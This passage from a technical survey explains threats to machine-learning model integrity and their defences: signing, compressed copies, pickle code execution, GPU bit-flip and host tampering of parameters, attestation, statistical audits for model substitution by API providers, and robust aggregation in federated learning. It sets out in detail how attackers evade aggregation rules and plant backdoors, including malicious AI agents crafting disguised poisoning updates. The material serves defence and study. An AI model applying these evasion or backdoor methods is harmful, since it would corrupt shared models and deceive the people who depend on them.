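Someone who steals a publisher's signing key can sign altered models. Sigstore's short-lived keys reduce this risk, but an intruder who takes over the publisher's account can request a new certificate.

If a hub lets a stranger register the name of a deleted account, and recipients identify publishers by account name, the stranger can sign new models that pass the check. A hub can prevent this by never reissuing a name, or by tying signatures to a permanent account number. Buyers of expired domains can similarly exploit old lists of image addresses that point to those domains.

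*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) notes that nothing on the open hubs shows whether an uploaded model is the one its developers meant to train. An insider could change the parameters after training but before signing, so CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible and again on publication. A signature alone also does not prevent rollback to an old version.

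A valid signature also does not show that a model's contents can be trusted, since the model may have already contained a backdoor when it was signed. CoSAI suggests that publishers add signed claims about a model, such as its test score or the data used to train it. The signature then shows who made the claim, and recipients can stop trusting a publisher who turns out to have lied. Proving how the parameters were trained requires other methods.

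### Compressed copies

Many people who run a model on their own computer use a smaller copy, often from somebody else, instead of the files that its maker signed. Quantization makes these copies smaller by storing each parameter in fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16. The common GGUF format divides the parameters into blocks and stores a small whole number for each parameter and a shared scale for each block. With a scale of 0.1, for example, the whole number 5 stands for 0.5.

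The maker's signature does not cover a compressed copy of the model, because compression changes every hash. Whoever compressed the model could sign the copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a cheat could sign a tampered copy just as easily. To link the copy to the original, someone has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, leaving out two that contained no model in that format. For 148 of the 198, anyone could obtain the uncompressed parameters and any extra data used to compress them. But none recorded all the software and processor settings that produced the compressed copy, so none met the researchers' standard for independent checking.

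These settings matter because the program searches for the best scale for each block, and processors round the intermediate results differently. Two honest people can therefore compress the same model and get different files. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. Using only the models' description pages, they reproduced one. When they added the right compiler setting and the exact format of each part of the model, they reproduced seven on a standard PC processor. The compiler setting had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested for this, so publishers could fix much of the problem by choosing it and writing it down.

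A checker could instead accept small differences between the published copy and its own. Liu and Tsai found this unsafe because random changes to as many as 0.2% of the parameters, or a carefully targeted edit, could pass for legitimate variation. Even an exact match would show only that the parameters were compressed honestly, and the originals could still be harmful.

### Code hidden in model files

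Altered parameters can make a model give bad answers, but an attacker can also use some model files to take over the computer that opens them. Many older models are stored in pickle, a general format for saving Python data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and an attacker can add instructions that run any program. These run when the user opens the file, before the model has answered anything, even if the parameters are unaltered.

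Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed in 2022, stores only the parameters and their names, sizes and positions. The file contains no executable code, so loading it does not run an attacker's code unless the loading program itself has a flaw. The format does not show whether the parameters are right, and it does not protect users who also run a separate program that came with the model.

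A signature and a safe format solve different problems. A malicious publisher can sign a pickle file, and an attacker can change a number in an unsigned safetensors file. CoSAI gives the example of an organisation that refuses all pickle files, whoever signed them.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about two million models on Hugging Face and found that 6.6% of the models released with parameters used safetensors. That is surprisingly low for a format that became the default in 2023. Every model counts equally in this figure, whether or not anyone downloads it, so it does not show how often users load unsafe files.

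### Parameters that change in memory

To run a model, a computer copies its parameters from a file into memory, usually that of a graphics processor (GPU). A signature check covers only the file, so if a bit in memory changes afterwards, the file still passes but the model runs with a different parameter.

Faulty hardware can flip bits by accident, and an attacker can do it deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to touch. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto did this on a GPU with an attack called GPUHammer. Flipping one bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% (Osborne, 2026, *AI’s hidden attack surface*).

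Changing one bit can have a large effect because of its position in the number. In the earlier example, changing the first bit of the exponent turned 0.5 into 32,768, while changing the last bit of the fraction would have made it about 0.5005. The huge value then enters the calculations of every later layer. iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack* also reports that cloud customers often share a GPU, so the attacker could be another customer.

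In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium reported attacks that are harder to notice than one that makes a model suddenly get everything wrong. According to a Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the company's researchers remotely altered a running model's parameters so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another demonstration, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and users would notice nothing.

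Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that Eclypsium considers the host, the computer on which the model runs, the easiest target. The host's operating system, drivers and firmware (the low-level software built into its parts) all have some control over what is in memory, so an intruder who controls one of them may be able to rewrite the model's parameters directly.

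Eclypsium sells protection against such intrusions, and its demonstrations do not show that anyone has carried out the attack on a real service. But 何 reports that two independent hardware experts endorsed the findings. NVIDIA, whose equipment Eclypsium used, replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong controls on memory access block them. Both positions can be true, because the attack matters most where an operator has left those controls off or an intruder has bypassed them.

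Error-correcting memory is the usual defence against flipped bits. It stores check bits with the data and uses them to find and repair errors. A standard scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct one wrong bit or detect two. It needs an eighth more memory and is somewhat slower, because the hardware has to do the checking. Three or more flips in the same 64 bits can go undetected. The scheme also doesn't protect against an intruder on the host, because when software writes a new parameter in the normal way, the memory computes correct check bits for it.

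Repeated checksums can catch that kind of change. A program hashes the parameters in memory from time to time and compares the result with the value it computed when it loaded them. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, on hardware that reads 2,000 gigabytes a second. One check takes at least

$$\frac{140 \text{ GB}}{2{,}000 \text{ GB/s}} = 0.07 \text{ seconds}$$

Running the full check once a minute would use a little over 0.1% of the machine's time, or more if computing the hash is slower than reading the memory. Checking a random sample of blocks takes less time but is likely to miss small changes. If an attacker has altered one block out of a million, a check of 1,000 random blocks has a 0.1% chance of including it.

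Even with a full check every minute, an attacker can change a parameter after one check, wait until the system answers a particular user, and restore the parameter before the next check. An attacker with full control of the host can also alter the checking program, so the evidence has to come from something the host does not control.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. They can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which program is running there. A user who wants to check a remote model could proceed like this:

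1. The user sends the machine a random number.
2. The processor hashes the program in the protected area, then signs the hash and the random number with a private key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The user checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The random number shows that the statement is new and not a recording.
4. The user compares the hash with that of the program that should be running.

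The statement identifies the program, but not necessarily the parameters, which the program usually loads from separate files. To identify the parameters too, the program has to hash those files as it loads them and either include the hash in the statement or stop loading if the hash is wrong. The user can then compare the hash with the maker's signed manifest.

A maker can also use attestation to protect its parameters from the company that hosts them. It sends the files encrypted and releases the key only to a machine with the right attestation. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that the machine then has to decrypt the parameters because the calculation needs their actual values. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, such a system should keep the parameters hidden even from the host's administrators.

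NVIDIA also says the system does not protect against malicious software from the model's own provider, flaws in the program that runs the model, a dishonest administrator in charge of the keys, or physical attacks on the hardware. It does not protect against side-channel attacks either, in which an attacker learns secrets from indirect signs such as timing. These limits follow from how attestation works, since a processor can accurately report the hash of a bad program. The user has to know which program the hash identifies, so someone usually has to publish the program and others must be able to rebuild it exactly. Liu and Tsai's trouble with compressed models suggests that this takes a lot of careful record-keeping.

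### Testing a service by its answers

Without attestation from the provider, the customer sees only the text that comes back. A dishonest provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model and charging for the advertised one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of doing this without getting caught. The provider can run a compressed version of the advertised model, mix answers from the advertised model and a cheaper one at random, or recognise standard test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

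If the maker has published the parameters, a customer can run the published model on a trusted machine and compare its answers with the provider's. Language models generate text partly at random, so two copies of the same model rarely give identical answers, and the customer has to compare many answers statistically.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The customer collects several answers to each prompt from both the service and the reference model, and measures how similar they are. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the service, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the reference model, and $k$ measures the similarity of two answers, the test estimates

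$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many pairs. If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. A clearly positive result means the models or their settings differ.

A provider might notice a customer who repeatedly asks the same thing. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic and takes one answer from the service for each. The customer generates many reference answers to the same prompt, 100 in one later version, then ranks them and the service's answer by how probable their words are under the reference model. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If its answers cluster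 near one end over many prompts, something has changed.

Honest providers also change things. They choose how random the answers are, discourage repetition, or add standing instructions of their own, and they often do not document these choices. A test that compares a service with one fixed set-up can mistake these differences for fraud. In *API-TAIL* (2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues built a test that tolerates them. It starts from how surprising each answer is to the reference model. For an answer of $L$ tokens,

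$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L} (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L} \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is how surprising the token at position $t$ was, $H_t$ is the surprise that the reference model would expect there, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprise. An answer from the real model should have a $z$ near zero. One that contains words the model would hardly ever choose can have a large one.

The test next adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the reference model's choices are, until the scores of all the answers together are as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the effect of an honest provider's settings, because they shift all the answers in a similar way. A substitute model affects only some of the answers, so those still stand out after the adjustment. The test counts the answers with a $z$ above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the real model would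 normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups. That limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200 in these experiments.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services running one of two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, with ordinary settings. With 200 requests, the highest false alarm rate for an honest service was 6.9%, and most were below 1%. They then simulated fraud by replacing a tenth of the advertised model's answers with real answers from a substitute model. The table shows the share of simulated audits that raised an alarm for short answers (at most 30 tokens) and long ones (up to 400).

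| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own service | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
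| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test almost always caught models from another family, but it often missed the previous release of the same model, which a dishonest provider could keep selling under the new name. More requests usually helped. With 400 requests, the detection rates for the first substitute rose to 62% and 93%. More requests did not help with long answers from the developer's own service, where the test caught at most 7% of cases even when a quarter of the answers came from the old release.

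The test also mostly did not flag compressed copies. It raised an alarm in at most 0.3% of audits of three services that ran Qwen3.8-27B in a 4-bit format. For five services that ran Gemma-4-31B-it in the same format, it raised an alarm in at most 1.3% of audits on short answers and between 2% and 53% on long ones. This is partly by design, because the set-ups the test treats as legitimate include compressed versions, so customers who object to compression need a stricter test.

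The test can also raise an alarm when there is no fraud. One service openly adds its own standing instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Repeated audits also make a false alarm more likely. Of the 26 honest services, the one with the highest false alarm rate would have about a 51% chance of being flagged at least once in ten audits with new prompts each time.

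Mei and colleagues also ran versions of the two older tests on short answers, and neither detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. They had adapted both tests and required them to tolerate the same wide range of set-ups, whereas Gao and colleagues had allowed only for differences in numerical precision. In a separate check on the Qwen model, with sampling closer to the original design and ten answers per prompt, Model Equality Testing still missed substitutions of up to 25%. The comparison suggests that the older tests struggle when the customer doesn't know an honest provider's settings. It doesn't suggest that they fail when the settings are known.

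One audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, plus two to eight minutes on a GPU, so a customer could afford to run it regularly. But the customer needs a copy of the real parameters to compute the scores, so an outside customer cannot run the test on a model whose maker keeps its parameters secret.

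## How can updates from untrusted senders be combined?

In federated learning, the server cannot inspect the participants' data, so it needs to combine their updates in a way that limits the damage a few bad senders can do.

Suppose five participants report how much one parameter should rise, and they send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100. The first four are honest and average 1.0, but all five average 20.8. If the attacker knows that the honest values add up to 4.0, it can set the average to any number it wants. To get 5, it sends 21. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that one bad sender can set the result of any weighted average this way, as long as its weight is not zero. In this field, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may do anything, because of malice or a fault.

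### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The median is the middle value after sorting, which is 1.0 here. A model has many parameters, and the server takes the median of each one separately.

The trimmed mean also works on one parameter at a time. The server discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Without 0.9 and 100, the average is 3.1/3, or about 1.03. This discards an honest value, 0.9, because the server can't know whether the attacker will send a high value or a low one.

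Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. The server first assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ senders are bad. It then gives each update a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

Here $V_i$ is the update from sender $i$, and $N(i)$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to it. An update's score is the sum of its squared distances to those neighbours. The server uses only the update with the lowest score.

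With five senders and one assumed bad, each update has two neighbours. The scores are:

- 0.01 for each 1.0, whose neighbours are the other 1.0 and either 0.9 or 1.1
- 0.02 for 0.9 and for 1.1
- about 19,600 for 100

Krum therefore returns 1.0. When updates tie, it takes the one from the sender with the lowest identification number.

Two attackers working together can defeat the simpler rule of choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose five honest senders report 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, one attacker sends 100, and its accomplice sends 17.5. The average of all seven is 17.5, and the average minimises the sum of squared distances, so the simpler rule chooses the accomplice's update. With two senders assumed bad, Krum scores each update by its squared distances to only its three nearest neighbours and chooses the lowest score. The accomplice's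 update scores more than 800, while an honest 1.0 scores 0.01. Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, where $n$ is the number of senders and $f$ is the number assumed bad, so tolerating one bad sender takes at least five senders in total.

Krum uses only one sender's update each round, so it discards most honest updates. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared the rules on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 1,000 participants whose data differed. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy and Krum 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates, reached 86.2%. The trimmed mean matched plain averaging, and the median reached 84.2%.

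Krum and Multi-Krum are also slow with many senders, because the server has to compare every pair of updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the largest rounds in real systems at about 5,000 participants. A round of that size requires about 12.5 million comparisons, each covering every parameter in the model.

### Clipping and a clean reference

Norm clipping is much cheaper. The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The server picks a maximum length $M$, shrinks any longer update to that length, and averages the results:

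$$\Delta' = \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta\rVert / M)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the original update and $\Delta'$ is the clipped one. With a limit of 2, the bad value of 100 becomes 2 and the average of the five is 1.2, which is still wrong but much less so than 20.8. Clipping doesn't exclude any sender, so an attacker keeps as much influence as the limit allows, and someone has to choose that limit.

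The rules so far have only the senders to compare with one another. FLTrust gives the server a reference of its own, a small dataset that it knows to be clean. In each round:

1. The server trains on its clean data and obtains its own update, $g_0$.
2. It compares the direction of each participant's update, $g_i$, with the direction of $g_0$. The score $S_i$ is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An update that points away from the server's also scores 0.
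3. It rescales each update to the length of $g_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their scores:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i S_i}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (3, 4). One participant sends (6, 8), another sends (4, 3), and an attacker sends (−300, −400). Their scores are 1, 0.96 and 0. The first update shrinks to (3, 4), the second already has the same length as the server's, and the third is excluded because its score is 0. The average, weighted by score, is about (3.5, 3.5).

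Unusually, FLTrust does not need a majority of honest senders, but it depends on the server's clean dataset. If the scans in that dataset include no cases of a rare disease, the one hospital that treats the disease may get a low score even if its update is honest.

*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without a trusted server. Every participant uses a public dataset to train a "judge", a small model that learns what normal training looks like from statistics on how gradients change. The participants test one another's judges on clean data and elect one by encrypted vote. They then run each update through the elected judge and accept the update only if more than half of them vote for it. This still relies on an honest majority and a clean public dataset. Carney and colleagues designed the method only for attackers who train on wrongly labelled data, not for those who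 write their updates directly.

### Small biases

An attacker who sends 100 is easy to stop. It could instead send 0.9, the same value as one of the honest senders. The table below shows what each rule returns. In the last column, the honest senders report 0.95, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.05, so their average is still 1.0.

| Rule | Bad value 100 | Bad value 0.9 | Bad value 0.9, other honest values |
|---|---|---|---|
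| Plain average | 20.8 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0, in a tie with 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clipping at 2 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In the middle column, the median is right only because two honest senders happened to send exactly 1.0. Krum is right only because of its tie-break, and would have returned 0.9 if the attacker had been listed first. In the last column, every rule's result is too low, and none is closer to the truth than plain averaging. The median and Krum favour values in the middle or close together, so an attacker who sends a common value can gain influence.

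Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg turned this weakness into an attack in *A Little Is Enough* (2019). Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of poisoning attacks, explain how it works. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values. They all send

$$\mu - z\sigma$$

and choose $z$ so that enough honest senders lie even further out. Take 50 senders, 10 of them malicious. The attackers need 16 honest values below their own to make up a majority of 26. If the honest values follow a bell curve, 16 of the 40 lie more than a quarter of a standard deviation below the average, so the attackers set $z$ to about 0.25. After sorting, the 16 lowest values are honest and the next ten are the attackers'. The median of 50 values lies between the 25th and the 26th, which both belong to the attackers.

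A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation is well within the normal range, but the attackers can apply it to every parameter in every round. It can also reverse the direction of training. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose average is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which an honest sender reported, but it moves the model in the wrong direction. This can happen when the honest senders disagree by more than the size of their average, as they may late in training, when the average change is close to zero. Krum's guarantee also assumes that the honest updates vary little compared with the true gradient.

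The same paper describes an attack on Krum in which every attacker sends the same small, reversed version of the honest average. These copies are at zero distance from one another, so they get low scores. The proof covers the worst case, with as many malicious senders as Krum allows.

These attacks are sensitive to their settings. When Zhang and colleagues tried the 2019 attack on handwritten digits, with participants whose data differed, average accuracy across the defences fell from 94% to 32%. On CIFAR-10, with participants whose data was similar, it hardly changed, from 74.7% to 74.4%. They think the formula gave too small a $z$ for that dataset. Two of the crudest attacks, random noise and updates with reversed signs, did more damage than the 2019 attack when averaged over all their CIFAR-10 experiments.

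### Backdoors in shared models

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor has to change the shared model without making it noticeably worse. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed how one participant could do this in a single round, with a method now known as model replacement. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attacker first trains a copy of the model, $X$, that contains the backdoor. During this training it also penalises $X$ for looking unusual by whatever measure the server might use. It then multiplies its update by the number of senders. If the shared model is $w_t$ and there are $n$ senders with equal weight, the average change is

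$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(n\,(X - w_t) + \text{sum of the other changes}\Big) = (X - w_t) + \frac{\text{sum of the other changes}}{n}$$

*Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (Al Mallah, López and colleagues, 2021) explains that this works best late in training, when the honest senders' changes mostly cancel out. The last term is then close to zero, and the new shared model is almost exactly $X$. An attacker who does not know the number of senders can find a suitable multiplier by trial and error.

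With 50 senders, this update is 50 times as long as it would otherwise be, so norm clipping weakens the attack. Later attackers found ways to plant backdoors without such long updates. In a distributed backdoor, several attackers each train on one piece of the trigger, and afterwards they use only the complete trigger. In an edge-case backdoor, the attacker picks inputs that honest participants rarely have, such as digits in the handwriting of old documents, so honest training seldom corrects the mistake. The Neurotoxin attack changes only parameters that honest participants rarely update, which helps the backdoor survive later rounds.

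### What no rule can do

If half or more of the senders are bad, no rule that relies on the updates alone can work in general. For example, if three senders report 1 and three report 5, the server cannot tell from the reports which three are honest.

An honest majority is not enough to recover the honest average exactly. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, state the limit for every possible rule:

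$$\max\ \frac{\lVert F - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}\ \ge\ \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

There are $n$ senders, of whom $f$ are bad. $S$ is the group of honest senders, $|S|$ is their number, $x_i$ is the update from sender $i$, $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the honest updates, and $F$ is the rule's output. The top of the fraction is the squared error, and the bottom is the variance of the honest updates, which measures how much they differ. The maximum is over all possible updates and all choices of which senders are honest.

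A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose four senders report 0, one reports 1, and one of the five is bad. If the bad sender reported 1, all the honest senders agree on 0, so a sensible rule has to return 0. If the bad sender is one of the four that reported 0, the server receives the same five numbers and still returns 0, but the honest average is 0.25. The squared error is then 0.0625 and the variance of the honest values is 0.1875. Their ratio is one third, which is what $f/(n-2f)$ gives for $n=5$ and $f=1$.

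With 100 senders, the limit is 0.125 if 10 are bad, 2 if 40 are bad and 24.5 if 49 are bad. A smaller coefficient means a better worst case, and coefficients differ a good deal between rules. With one bad sender among 50, the universal limit is about 0.02, but Bareilles and colleagues show that Krum's coefficient is at least 0.96, probably because Krum returns a single sender's update instead of an average. Bareilles and colleagues also gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after its invention. Their formulas put Multi-Krum's coefficient at no more than about 1.5 in the same example, and Krum's at no more than about 5.9.

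More training does not remove the error if honest participants have different data. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, restate a result of Karimireddy and colleagues: in the worst case, the squared gradient at the end of training cannot be guaranteed to fall below something proportional to

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2$$

where $G^2$ is an upper limit on how much the honest participants' gradients differ from their average. A gradient of zero would mean that small changes could no longer improve the model for the honest participants as a group. If their data are all alike, $G$ is zero and the limit disappears. Otherwise, an honest sender with unusual data looks much like an attacker. Al Mallah and colleagues add that federated learning is supposed to benefit from such senders, so a server that rejects them loses part of what it set out to learn.

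A good method can get close to this limit. Allouah and colleagues first replace each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, and then apply an ordinary rule. In the last column of the table of small biases, this step would move Krum's result from 0.9 to 0.95. Karimireddy and colleagues had proposed bucketing, which averages random groups of updates, but Allouah and colleagues point out that the random grouping weakens protection in the worst case.

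AttestedFL, a system by Al Mallah and colleagues, judges each sender by its history. It checks whether a participant's model is approaching the shared one, how the direction of its updates changes, and whether its performance on test data is improving. It removes participants that do not appear to be training. It does not need a limit on the number of attackers, but it is designed to detect sabotage. A participant planting a backdoor is still training towards a goal, so it may pass these checks.

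### How the rules compare in tests

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on two datasets, with participants holding either similar or differing data. The table shows their results on handwritten digits when participants sent an update after every training step. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 97% with similar data and 94% with differing data. The model-poisoning columns give average accuracy under eight attacks meant to ruin the model. The targeted columns give the average success rate of seven attacks, mostly backdoors, meant to cause particular mistakes. FLAME, in the last row, groups updates by direction, clips those in the main group and adds random noise.

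| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning, similar data | Same, differing data | Success of targeted attacks, similar data | Same, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71% | 47% | 78% | 63% |
| Median | 92% | 52% | 21% | 39% |
| Trimmed mean | 73% | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| Krum | 70% | 46% | 12% | 39% |
| Multi-Krum | 70% | 46% | 12% | 44% |
| Norm clipping | 83% | 62% | 78% | 65% |
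| FLTrust | 95% | 88% | 20% | 20% |
| FLAME | 94% | 55% | 12% | 30% |

Krum was no better than plain averaging at keeping the model accurate, but much better at blocking targeted attacks. Norm clipping kept the model more accurate than plain averaging did, but made no difference to targeted attacks here, probably because most of them do not rely on very long updates. Bucketing with Krum gave the lowest accuracy of all the defences under model poisoning, at 52% with similar data and 26% with differing data.

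FLTrust has the best results in this table, but it had the advantage of clean data much like the participants' own. It also did less well on CIFAR-10, where targeted attacks succeeded about 46% of the time, compared with 9% for Krum. The server's operator therefore has to decide which kind of attack is the greater concern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there are almost no robust defences against either kind of attack when participants' data differ.

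Later work has found much the same. In *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), rules without protection were the most accurate when nobody attacked, and plain averaging got worse when attackers trained on wrong labels. Krum tended to overfit (fit its training examples too closely) in the backdoor tests. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) traces the remaining weakness to what each rule assumes about updates. The median and trimmed mean assume that bad updates have extreme values, and Krum assumes that honest updates lie close together. An attacker who knows the assumption can design a bad update that the rule treats as honest. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, had already found that newer clipping and filtering rules were vulnerable to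 such attacks.

### How many senders are malicious?

In some of Zhang and colleagues' tests, 4 of the 20 participants were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, think such a large share is unrealistic for a system that trains on people's phones. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of them would mean controlling 250 million phones. The researchers estimate that a cheap phone costs $25, so buying that many would cost over $6 billion. An attacker could infect other people's phones instead, but would have to avoid detection and keep the malware working as the app changes. The researchers argue that anyone able to do that would make more money from bank fraud.

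They suggest that an attacker might realistically poison the data on up to 0.1% of phones, or write the updates sent by up to 0.01%. Plain averaging still worked fairly well at those levels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with poisoned data and to 82.9% with updates written by the attacker. On a dataset of shopping records, it fell from 85.4% to 85.3% with poisoned data and to 76.4% with the attacker's updates. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point.

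Plain averaging does well here because the server picks only a few participants in each round. If it picks 50 from a very large population in which 0.01% are malicious, about one round in 200 includes an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the highest accuracy that the model reached at any point in training. This favors plain averaging because a model can score well by learning a lot before the first attacker is picked, even though, as they also note, a single handcrafted update can stop all further learning. The case for norm clipping is stronger. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants malicious, it lost less than 5 percentage points of accuracy, and the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum lost none.

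The study also leaves out some of the most worrying cases. It covers only attacks that lower accuracy in general, not backdoors, and assumes that the operator has already dealt with fake accounts. For small groups of organisations such as banks, it treats handcrafted malicious updates as impractical because the members have contracts and professional security staff. That seems optimistic, since a dishonest employee or a long-term intruder could get around both. Zhang and colleagues object that the study barely covers larger groups of attackers, but they wrongly claim that it tested only model poisoning.

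A more recent attack relies on fake accounts. Xie, Fang and Gong observe in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) that earlier attackers coordinated within each round but not from one round to the next, so their effects partly cancelled out. Their attack, PoisonedFL, is designed to be consistent across rounds. They illustrate the problem with a server that uses the trimmed mean and has one fake participant for every five real ones, or about 17% of the total. That share is far above Shejwalkar and colleagues' range, and whether it is realistic depends mostly on how hard the operator makes it to open an account.

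The argument from cost is weakest for small groups. *Graph Representation-Based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied seven AI agents that trained a shared adapter to sort news stories into four topics. Two of the seven (29%) were malicious and had no training data of their own. They listened to the other agents' wireless transmissions, learned how the numbers in honest updates vary together, and wrote updates that followed the same pattern but made the shared model worse.

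The attack lowered the average accuracy of DistilBERT, a small language model, from about 92% to 82%, while the attack from *A Little Is Enough* lowered it only to 89%. With a second model, Pythia, accuracy dropped sharply and then swung between 25% and 70%. The malicious updates were about as far from the combined update as the honest ones, and pointed in similar directions. Cai and colleagues conclude that the attack evades defences that compare distances or directions, but they tested it only on a server that used a plain weighted average, not against Krum or any other robust rule. The attack also depends on reading other agents' updates, which encryption on the wireless link would prevent.

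Even so, Krum's guarantee covers at most two bad agents in a group of seven, and none in a group of four. The server also has to see each agent's update to apply Krum, the median or the trimmed mean, which is a problem if the agents want to keep their updates secret.

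## Can an update be checked while it stays secret?

Participants in federated learning don't share their data, but the updates they send can reveal some of it. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) lists what an attacker may learn from an update: whether a particular record was in the training data, whether the data have some property, such as the presence of a disease, and sometimes the records themselves. Many systems therefore hide each update from the server and reveal only the total. But *EIFFeL* (2021) points out that a server can't check an update it can't read, so a participant can poison the model without detection.

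### Adding updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals the sum of the updates but no single update. In a common version, each pair of senders agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One sender adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum. Suppose senders A, B and C hold the updates 3, 5 and 4. A and B agree on the mask 7, A and C on 2, and B and C on 6.

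| Sender | Value | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +7 + 2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | −7 + 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | −2 − 6 | −4 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

If C loses its connection before sending, the server gets 12 + 4 = 16, although A and B's values add up to only 8. The other 8 comes from their masks with C. Senders therefore give one another pieces of their secrets in advance. If enough of them stay online, they can help the server remove the leftover masks.

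Suppose that C submits 400 instead of 4. The server receives 392 from C and computes a total of 408. In this small example, 392 looks suspicious, but real systems choose masks from a huge range and let the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If they wrap around at 1,000, an honest C sends 996 instead of −4, so 392 does not stand out. The server has a wrong total and cannot tell who caused it. It also cannot use Krum, the median or the trimmed mean.

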